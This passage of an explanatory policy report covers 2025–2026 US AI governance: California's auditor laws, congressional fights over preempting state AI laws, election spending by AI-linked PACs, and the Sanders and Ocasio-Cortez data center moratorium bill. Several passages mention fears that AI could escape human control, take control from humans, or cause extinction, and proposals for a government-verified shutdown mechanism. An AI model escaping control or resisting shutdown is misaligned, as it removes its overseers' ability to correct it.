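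Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's political arm did not, and a newer safety group, Secure AI Project, took its place. The partnership thus continued after the veto, but with a bill much closer to what the companies could accept.

### The auditor laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may inspect AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve independent organizations that assess models. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law to register with the state starting in 2029. An auditor cannot have a financial interest in the result or evaluate its own earlier work. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both laws. OpenAI also promised, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, to work for international agreement on when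 AI development should slow down or stop.

Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. A company that does may find it easier to defend itself if someone sues over harm from its AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This gives careful companies a reason to volunteer, but a company that expects to fail an audit can decline. An earlier version of SB 813, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a commission to write standards for AI assessments. The final law instead has an existing agency run a voluntary system.

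Bauer-Kahan told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry could not "grade its own homework", repeating an argument from the SB 1047 debate. The Future of Life Institute had used almost the same words in 2024 to ask for compulsory audits, which Wiener included in the final version of the bill. OpenAI opposed that bill but accepted an audit law two years later, after the audits had become optional.

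It is unclear whether SB 1047's original supporters regard the new laws as an adequate replacement. Safety advocates have some reason for patience, because registered auditors will be ready if a later government wants to require audits. On September 18 Newsom also ordered the state to speed up the new system and to study two stronger measures: independent inspectors inside the leading AI companies and a shutdown mechanism that the government would verify. If legislators adopt them, California will return to ideas in the bill he vetoed and go further than the bill did on inspectors.

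The laws offer the other partners much less. They do not deal with actors' likenesses, and an audit will help an unfairly dismissed worker only if some other law makes the dismissal illegal. The unions pursued such laws separately, at first with little success. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI if He Wants to Be President* recounts that in 2025 Newsom vetoed some union-backed AI bills and others failed in the legislature. On September 30, 2026, he signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which stops employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the state's labor federation sponsored the bill and that the California Chamber of Commerce, which had also opposed SB 1047, led the opposition.

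## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could override state AI laws, including California's, by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or by barring states from legislating on AI at all. Both are called preemption. Technology companies and the Trump administration have wanted it since 2025. So far they have been stopped by a mixed group of opponents, including union leaders, Republican governors, safety advocates and senators who worry about children online.

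### From a ten-year ban to a three-year freeze

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was "instrumental" in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

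The vote margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain, and supporters of preemption soon tried again.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Block them for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | Provision in the annual defense bill | Override them | It failed |
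| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenge them in court and penalize states that have "onerous" ones | Agencies carried out only part of it |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Forbid states to regulate AI development | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Freeze laws on how companies build models for three years | Its authors split it into 11 bills |
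| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | One of its two authors is rewriting it |

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by May, the Commerce Department's review of which laws to target had stalled.

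The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices. But Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

The June draft offered more in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check every six months whether the companies were following them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Unlike California's SB 53, the draft would require audits, but that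 requirement would expire after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed it.

Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting state laws. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, pointed out that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. These problems are a good reason to fix the age rules but a poor reason to cancel SB 53, whose most detailed duties fall only on large companies.

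### What each opponent was protecting

Unions and civil rights groups were protecting limits on how employers use AI. A ten-year ban on state rules would probably have blocked California's "No Robo Bosses Act". Later proposals were narrower. The June draft would have frozen state laws on building AI but let states enforce labor, civil rights and privacy laws.

Child safety mattered to Republicans as well as Democrats. Blackburn had long promoted bills to protect children online. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not target state child safety laws. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that House Republican leaders later considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. This would have forced some opponents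 of preemption to choose between protections for children and the powers of their own states.

Writers and performers had a narrower interest, because copyright is mostly a federal matter. In its March framework, the White House viewed training AI on copyrighted work as legal but left the question to the courts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). State disclosure laws can help artists find out whether a company used their work, but the June draft would have canceled one of them, California's AB 2013 on training data.

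Safety advocates wanted to keep SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly. The version New York's legislature passed required large AI companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. They also had to ensure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in losses, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The version signed in December 2025 is closer to SB 53 and relies on published protocols and reports of safety breaches.

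Conservative states were defending their own right to legislate. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" and promised to continue regulating AI. Texas, also under Republican control, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. A federal law based on the March framework would forbid states to regulate AI development, which could cancel parts of the Texas law. A Texas legislator might therefore oppose preemption without wanting a law like SB 53.

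### Why blocking a law takes less agreement

Senators can vote together against a ban on state AI laws without liking, or even reading, the laws their colleagues want to protect. Suppose five senators each want to save one state law. The first is protecting a rule on chatbots for teenagers, and the second a limit on software that fires people. The third wants to protect songwriters, the fourth wants AI companies to publish safety plans, and the fifth simply thinks Washington should leave Texas alone. If the ban fails, all five laws stay in force.

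The five senators only had to agree to reject the ban in order to block it, but they would have to agree on one text to write a federal AI law. Even an incompletely theorized agreement requires people to accept the same rule. The fifth senator might refuse to tell employers in Texas how to fire people, and the second might refuse to support a bill without such a rule.

The legislative process also favors a bill's opponents. Most bills need a majority in the House, 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the president's signature, and opponents have to win at only one of these stages.

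But drafters can break up a coalition that is blocking preemption by exempting the laws its members care about. Since 2025 they have offered to exempt child safety laws, then labor and civil rights laws, and by July 2026 the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state duties covered only three subjects. State frontier safety laws were the most clearly at risk, and the bill offered safety advocates federal versions of them. If every exemption fully protected the laws it was meant to cover, a union would have little of its own at stake.

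Unions had reason to suspect that the exemptions had gaps. A company that adapts a model to screen job applicants uses AI but arguably also develops it. If a court treated the company as a developer, the federal ban might block a state rule on its screening software. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI all rejected the June draft, even though it exempted labor and civil rights laws.

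### What labor wants from Congress

That spring, 40 organizations had written to Congress about what a federal law should contain. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. Their letter, reproduced in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026), says employers use AI in ways that can threaten workers' rights, privacy and economic security, and that a power imbalance in the labor market makes this worse.

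The signatories ask for a national baseline of protection, centered on workers' rights, that states may exceed. They say the federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". For example, if Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. The signatories fear that a ceiling would lock in rules that soon become obsolete.

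The letter is less specific about the baseline. The signatories praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labor market data, but do not endorse any by name or say what an employer should have to do before replacing staff. They urge the House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who know about labor protections. This vagueness probably made it easier for so many groups to sign, as it had with the British unions' letter to Rishi Sunak in 2023, but a letter this vague would not settle an argument over the text of a bill.

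The original signatories included SEIU, the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. They also included two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after the letter had gone to Congress.

Unlike the institute's 2023 pause letter, this one does not mention extinction or superintelligence, so a union could sign without taking a position on either. The safety groups gave up little by signing, because a federal floor would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as a state law on workplace surveillance. The signatories' warning that AI risks keep changing applies to all three laws.

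### Leading the Future, Public First and Alex Bores

While Congress debated preemption, both sides spent heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman help fund, wants light federal rules instead of state ones. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One PAC supports Democrats, one supports Republicans and one supports both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

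Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Journalists assumed the first gift would pay for campaign ads until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that the company had barred this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the restriction applies to both gifts.

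The restriction limits Anthropic's role in electoral politics but doesn't end it. The nonprofit can still run ads that praise a politician's position on AI without telling anyone how to vote, and Anthropic's money may free up other donors' money for campaigns. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that millions more on the Public First side came from donors whose names are not public.

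The two networks' biggest fight was in Manhattan, where Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for the US House. Leading the Future made him its main target. One of its first ads said he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and cost New York jobs. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives these figures for outside spending:

| Spender | Side | Amount | Who paid |
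|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million | Andreessen's firm, Greg and Anna Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million | Public First's network |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety |

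Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 35 percent to 39 percent with most of the votes counted. Bores's allies on AI had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Lasher started as the favorite, with support from the district's retiring congressman, the governor and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who put at least $10 million into the race. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31 percent the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous.

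The result did little for the industry's policy either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that strong objections from OpenAI employees led Brockman to abandon a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

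By November, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, among them Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

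### The progressive objection to Anthropic's side

Some progressives object to Public First's money as well as Leading the Future's. Their main example is a March primary in North Carolina, where Nida Allam, a county commissioner running against corporate influence, challenged Representative Valerie Foushee from the left. The Jobs and Democracy PAC spent over $1.6 million to support Foushee in the final week (The Nation, 2026), and she won narrowly. Allam had run an ad attacking Foushee for benefiting from such spending (The Intercept, 2026).

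The Nation complains that each AI company poses as the good one while both oppose candidates who promise to take on the AI lobby. The American Prospect (2026) mocks Public First for trying to seem the "kinder, gentler AI super PAC". Both magazines attribute the PAC to Anthropic, which goes too far given the restriction on the company's gifts. But the objection applies to any donors with money in AI. If they can choose between two critics of the industry, they can choose the milder one, and Congress may end up with rules they find comfortable. Molly White, a technology critic quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), says the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

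Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, gives the usual reply in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. He would rather these PACs did not exist, but as long as the Supreme Court allows such spending, he prefers that some of it support regulation. Foushee said that contributions do not influence her work, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. She and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have since introduced a bill to prevent mass unemployment from AI. Foushee also co-chairs the House commission that unions wanted to influence.

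McGlynn's reply is convincing for Manhattan, where Leading the Future's ads would otherwise have gone largely unanswered, but less so for North Carolina, because Foushee and Allam both wanted to regulate AI and the money helped determine which candidate's approach to regulation won.

The partners could also split over preemption. Public First Action says it opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". An AI company might consider yearly audits adequate and, in return, accept a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules, a trade that labor ruled out in its letter.

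### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her November 19 summary replaces the ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, as the workers' letter had asked. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. That requirement addresses one of safety advocates' main fears.

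If federal law sets only a floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law is more protective. A state might require companies to report incidents within three days, but only those that kill people, while the federal law might allow 15 days but cover many more incidents. Companies would have a strong reason to sue over such cases, and for them a floor might leave the patchwork of state laws much as it is.

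Some opponents of the freeze want a different split between federal and state responsibilities. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He may not support the new version, because a federal floor would still let California go further than the federal government on catastrophic risks.

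Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes. She may go ahead without him in the House, where Democrats will have a majority of more than 80 seats in January. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, so even if all of them vote for the bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60. It will then need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

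## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centers, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run their models, until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs, electricity and the environment. Their proposal was blunter than the federal bills on audits and disclosure. Environmental groups had called for a moratorium first, mainly because of data centers' power and water use. Sanders also wanted it to slow AI down.

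### How Sanders came to talk about extinction

Jobs were Sanders's first concern about AI, and he continued to raise them. In a summer 2025 interview for Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he said the most important issue was whether workers would share in the gains from AI. He wanted a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and he expected employers to use the threat of automation to force pay cuts. He had also just spoken by phone with a leading AI expert, and he said the fear of losing control of AI was "not science fiction". He presented this as a fear other people held and proposed nothing to address it.

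That October, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his Senate HELP Committee minority staff, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had ChatGPT read federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. They admitted that the method was limited and that nobody knows what will happen. The estimate is weak, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of the labor market and employers do not always cut a job when a machine can do its tasks. The staff's proposed remedies, which included a robot tax and seats for workers on company boards, were not meant to slow AI down.

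Sanders's *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published in the Guardian on December 2, repeats the 100 million figure without mentioning ChatGPT. It begins and ends with the possibility that AI will take control of the planet from humans. By then he had held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton. Two weeks after the article, he endorsed a national moratorium on data centers, probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. He cited jobs and children's development as his reasons that day. In a separate interview that month, quoted in Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*, he said "we need to slow this thing down" and suggested the moratorium as one way to do it.

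Sanders used the occasion of a local moratorium, announced by Denver's mayor on February 23, 2026, to make a broader argument. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agrees with local officials about land, water and electricity, and adds his own concerns about mass unemployment and the chance that AI will "escape human control".

After introducing the bill, Sanders wrote for two conservative audiences. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published in the Wall Street Journal, he asks six times how the country can "rush forward", beginning with lost jobs and ending with the existential risk described by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, published by Fox News, is mostly about truck drivers, warehouse workers and office staff, and the threat to humanity comes "last, but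 certainly not least". Common Dreams reports that by September he was promising a bill to ban superintelligence and "pause AI development".

Over about a year, Sanders went from having heard about the risk of extinction to citing it as one of his reasons for legislation. The concern fit his existing politics. He had long objected to a few billionaires making decisions for everyone else, and he could object on the same grounds whether those decisions might lead to unemployment or extinction.

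### The Food & Water Watch letter

The demand for a moratorium came from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that first called for one in October 2025. Mitch Jones, who directs its policy work, recalls in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that most people dismissed the idea. On December 8 the group sent Congress a letter signed by more than 230 organizations. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) names Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Our Revolution, which grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, among the signers. Many of the others are small local groups, such as Iowa's 100 Grannies.

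The full text, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), gives five reasons:

1. If the number of data centers triples in five years, they will use as much electricity as about 30 million households.
2. Cooling them will take as much water as 18.5 million households use.
3. Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of their electricity.
4. Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of data centers.
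5. AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

The fifth is a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom the signatories call only "an AI executive". They do not mention AI escaping control, and the word "extinction" appears only in the name of one signatory, Extinction Rebellion's Portland branch. None of the national signatories is a union.

More than 520 groups signed a second letter in June 2026, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). By October, a partner organization of Food & Water Watch was asking Democrats to support a ban on superintelligence as well as the moratorium, in Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. It cited a poll in which 79 percent of voters prioritized AI safety over innovation. Sanders had taken the moratorium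 from the environmentalists, and at least some of them now accepted one of the safety advocates' main demands.

### What the bill would stop, and for how long

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term Sanders left undefined. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, about the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have equipment typical of AI, either racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each or liquid cooling that reaches individual components.

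Nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade one, although existing data centers could keep running. The moratorium would have no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to meet all the conditions below and expressly state that it was over.

| What new laws must ensure | Who mainly wants it |
|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release, checking for threats to workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" | Safety advocates and AI ethics researchers |
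| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Unions |
| The public shares the wealth of AI companies | Progressive legislators |
| New data centers do not raise consumers' bills | Households and consumer groups |
| They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environmental groups |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Local campaigns |
| They receive no government subsidy | Technology critics |
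| They create union jobs at prevailing wages | Building trades unions |

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. Even so, the bill would give the industry a reason to seek AI legislation instead of trying to prevent it. Companies can now keep building when Congress cannot agree on AI laws, but under a moratorium construction would stop until Congress did agree. However, 41 senators could filibuster a law lifting the moratorium, and they could always claim that Congress had not met the broadest conditions, since no law can guarantee, for example, that AI will displace no workers.

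The approval requirement also has a gap that matters to safety advocates. It applies only to products awaiting release, so Congress could meet every condition and still let companies test and use dangerous models internally.

Sanders opens the bill with findings that cover all his worries. In the first list, he quotes or describes nine business leaders and Hinton, who gives AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Several of the business leaders predict mass automation. Larry Ellison of Oracle predicts constant surveillance, and Mark Zuckerberg is included because Meta is building a data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The second list contains calls for regulation or a pause, including a long passage from the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement proposing a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders also gives the net worth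 of five of the men.

Sanders quotes no workers, union leaders or AI ethics researchers. Quoting executives is a good way to embarrass them, but it means the bill repeats their forecasts about their own products, a practice critics call criti-hype. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, predicts that most white-collar work will be automated within 18 months. If that forecast is wrong, opponents will hold it against the bill, although the complaints about electricity and subsidies do not depend on it.

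### Whether fewer data centers would slow AI

Sanders's office says the bill would "slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The reasoning is that companies improve their models partly by using more computing power to train them and run experiments. This requires chips, which need buildings with a large electricity supply. If construction stops, companies have to make do with the computing power they already have. They could get around this by building abroad, training more efficiently or getting more out of existing sites.

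Sanders anticipated the first of these. His bill would ban the export of chips and other computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would begin as soon as the bill passed, before even the United States had such laws, so it would probably cover almost every country, including close allies. The US depends on some of those allies for advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them. These allies might refuse to cooperate with a ban that kept them from using the chips.

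Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, argues that a halt would let China catch up. By his figures, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which is short of advanced chips. If these figures are right, China could not soon replace what America stopped building, and a halt combined with an export ban would slow AI worldwide. China could still narrow the gap, as Lacalle fears, because its own chipmakers would keep producing. The figures therefore support both Lacalle and Sanders, and choosing between them depends on whether one worries more about how fast AI advances or about which country leads.

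Improvements in efficiency are harder to legislate against than data center construction. Suppose that each year companies triple their computing power and researchers halve the amount needed for any given result. A company's effective computing power would then grow sixfold each year, or 36-fold in two years. If construction stopped but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would only double each year, and 36-fold growth would take a little over five years. These rates are made up, but they show how a moratorium could slow AI a great deal without stopping it. The real effect might be smaller, because a shortage of computing power would make efficiency more valuable, or larger, because researchers need computing power to discover more efficient methods.

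The moratorium's biggest weakness may be existing data centers. A company could shift computing power from serving customers to training its next model. It could also replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. The bill forbids "upgrading" but does not define the word. If it includes replacing chips, the moratorium would tightly limit computing power, and the limit would tighten as chips wore out. If it doesn't, companies could increase their computing power for years without any new construction.

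Fewer data centers would probably mean slower AI if the export ban holds and Congress defines upgrades strictly. But a slowdown would not make current systems safer, and the moratorium would restrict a site that runs hospital software as much as one that trains the most capable models. *Pausing isn't policy*, an article in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, asks what legislators plan to do with the time they gain and suggests that they "simply govern the actual technology". Supporters can answer that Congress has had years to do that and that a moratorium would force it to act. But Congress would then have to write the laws in a hurry, while companies that wanted to build pressed for weak ones.

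### Electricity and water

The evidence that data centers raise electricity bills is stronger for particular places than for the whole country. Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, as the letter's signatories say, but consumer prices rose about 16 percent, so electricity did not "drastically" outpace inflation. The national average also cannot show what caused the rise, since utilities also spend money on fuel, storm repairs and new power lines.

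Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found power costs had risen by 267 percent in five years in some areas with many data centers. This is stronger evidence because it compares the increase with data center locations. However, the figure describes the worst areas, and household bills rise by much less than the cost of power because they also cover wires and maintenance.

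A large new customer can raise or lower household bills. If a utility serves 100,000 homes and has $100 million a year in fixed costs, each home pays $1,000 a year. A data center that uses spare capacity and contributes $20 million a year lowers that to $800. But if the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on power plants to serve the data center, and the data center still pays only $20 million, each home pays $1,200.

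Regulators can prevent the second outcome by making data centers pay for what utilities build for them. Chamber of Progress, the industry group that opposed SB 1047, now proposes this for sites of 100 megawatts or more, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. The House has passed a much weaker bill that would require state regulators to consider such charges, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Chuck Schumer called the bill a "fraud" and persuaded Senate Democrats to block it.

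The figures for water are mostly projections. The signatories' estimate, equal to the water use of 18.5 million households, is based on the number of data centers tripling, and the amount also depends on how companies cool them. Recirculating water saves a lot but may use more electricity. A national total also doesn't show much about the effect on a drought-stricken county, where a single site could strain supplies. Estimates for individual sites vary too. In December Sanders wrote that Meta's Louisiana site would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes, and a few months later he wrote 1.6 million. The bill would improve the evidence by requiring the Energy Department to publish each site's water and energy use every quarter.

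If Congress made data center companies pay for their own power and recycle their water, many households and environmental groups would have less reason to support a moratorium. Safety advocates would have as much reason as before, because the companies could still train a model that nobody can control. Supporters of preemption tried to divide their opponents in a similar way, by exempting one group's laws after another. Sanders's long list of conditions guards against this kind of division, because no group gets its own demand met without the rest, but it works only if Congress passes the moratorium first.

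### Who agrees with whom

Ocasio-Cortez's version of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), contains the same findings as Sanders's, including Hinton's estimate. But she gave different reasons for the moratorium when they announced the Senate bill. She spoke of sexual deepfakes, rising electric bills, immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance, and more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 that she attributed to AI. She referred to the "existential harm AI poses to our society", while Sanders said at the same press conference that AI could threaten the survival of the human race.

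She also focuses on money in politics. She wants Democrats to refuse donations from the industry, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*. The Independent reports that in November 2025 she warned of an economic bubble in AI. People can support a halt whether they think companies are overbuilding for a technology that will disappoint investors or expect superintelligence and think the technology may become far too powerful.

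Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February 2026 and rejected the moratorium. Gambino reports in *'Slow this thing down'* that Khanna wants to "steer" AI and prefers a "Singapore model" for data centers, with renewable energy and efficient use of water. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, then resumed under stricter standards, so his model does not rule out a pause. Khanna's proposal would address many of the environmental complaints but do little to slow AI, because a solar-powered data center can train the same models as a gas-powered one.

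The building trades unions have the most to lose in the short term, because their members build data centers. An electrician with two years of work ahead on a site would lose it the day the bill passed, in return for a promise of union wages when construction resumed. A call center worker in another union might gain from the delay and lose nothing. *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), from the office of Rep. André Carson, quotes Carson, an Indiana Democrat and House cosponsor, as saying that data centers could create good union jobs but could also eliminate jobs. The clause on union labor looks like an attempt to win over the construction unions, but it offers them nothing during the moratorium.

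Technology critics at the AI Now Institute support a moratorium for reasons closer to Ocasio-Cortez's. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says a moratorium would give states, towns and utility regulators time to protect residents. It praises the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as a strong example, although it asks for a "time-bound" moratorium and the bill has no time limit.

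Safety advocates have reasons both to support and to oppose the bill. Many of them signed the 2023 pause letter, and the bill is the closest thing to a government-imposed pause that Congress has received. But it would do nothing about models that companies can already train, and it could tie a safety measure to fights over climate policy and wages. Brad Carson, who runs the safety group Public First Action, used the bill to warn the White House, which wanted light federal rules and no state ones. If it failed to get them, he told reporters, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." Without endorsing the moratorium, he was telling the industry's allies that they could accept moderate rules now or face Sanders's later. That threat works only if the moratorium has some chance of passing.

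The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a halt but says that its sponsors' partisan language could break up the local coalitions that made it popular. A Republican farmer who opposes a data center next door may not want to join a campaign against oligarchs. Sanders seems to have seen this problem, since his Fox News column does not criticize Republicans.

### From local bans to a bill in Congress

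Before Denver acted, smaller counties and towns in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had been passing temporary bans since August 2025. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March 2026. American Journal News, a pro-Democratic outlet, put the number in the hundreds by November in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Utilities have imposed pauses too. The AI Now Institute lists one that kept new data centers from connecting to AEP Ohio's grid until July 2025.

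States have moved more slowly. About a dozen considered moratoriums in early 2026, but most of the bills that advanced only required companies to give officials more information. Common Dreams reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul has announced a one-year moratorium, though in November American Journal News still described a statewide ban there as under consideration. Lacalle reports that Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals for large data centers in August and environmental permits in September. The incoming Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, promises to halt new projects until the state has safeguards.

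On November 3, voters in 40 jurisdictions across ten states voted on data center restrictions and approved nearly all of them. In an NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed new data centers in their communities. The opposition probably extends beyond people's own communities, because an ABC News poll found that 66 percent oppose building more anywhere in the country, compared with 72 percent who oppose them locally. These results don't show that voters want to slow AI, since people can object to a data center for other reasons, such as its noise.

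It is also unclear how much local bans slow the industry. Lacalle says opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, but a company that loses a site in one county can often build in another. A national moratorium would prevent that, which is one reason to want a federal law even if local campaigns keep winning.

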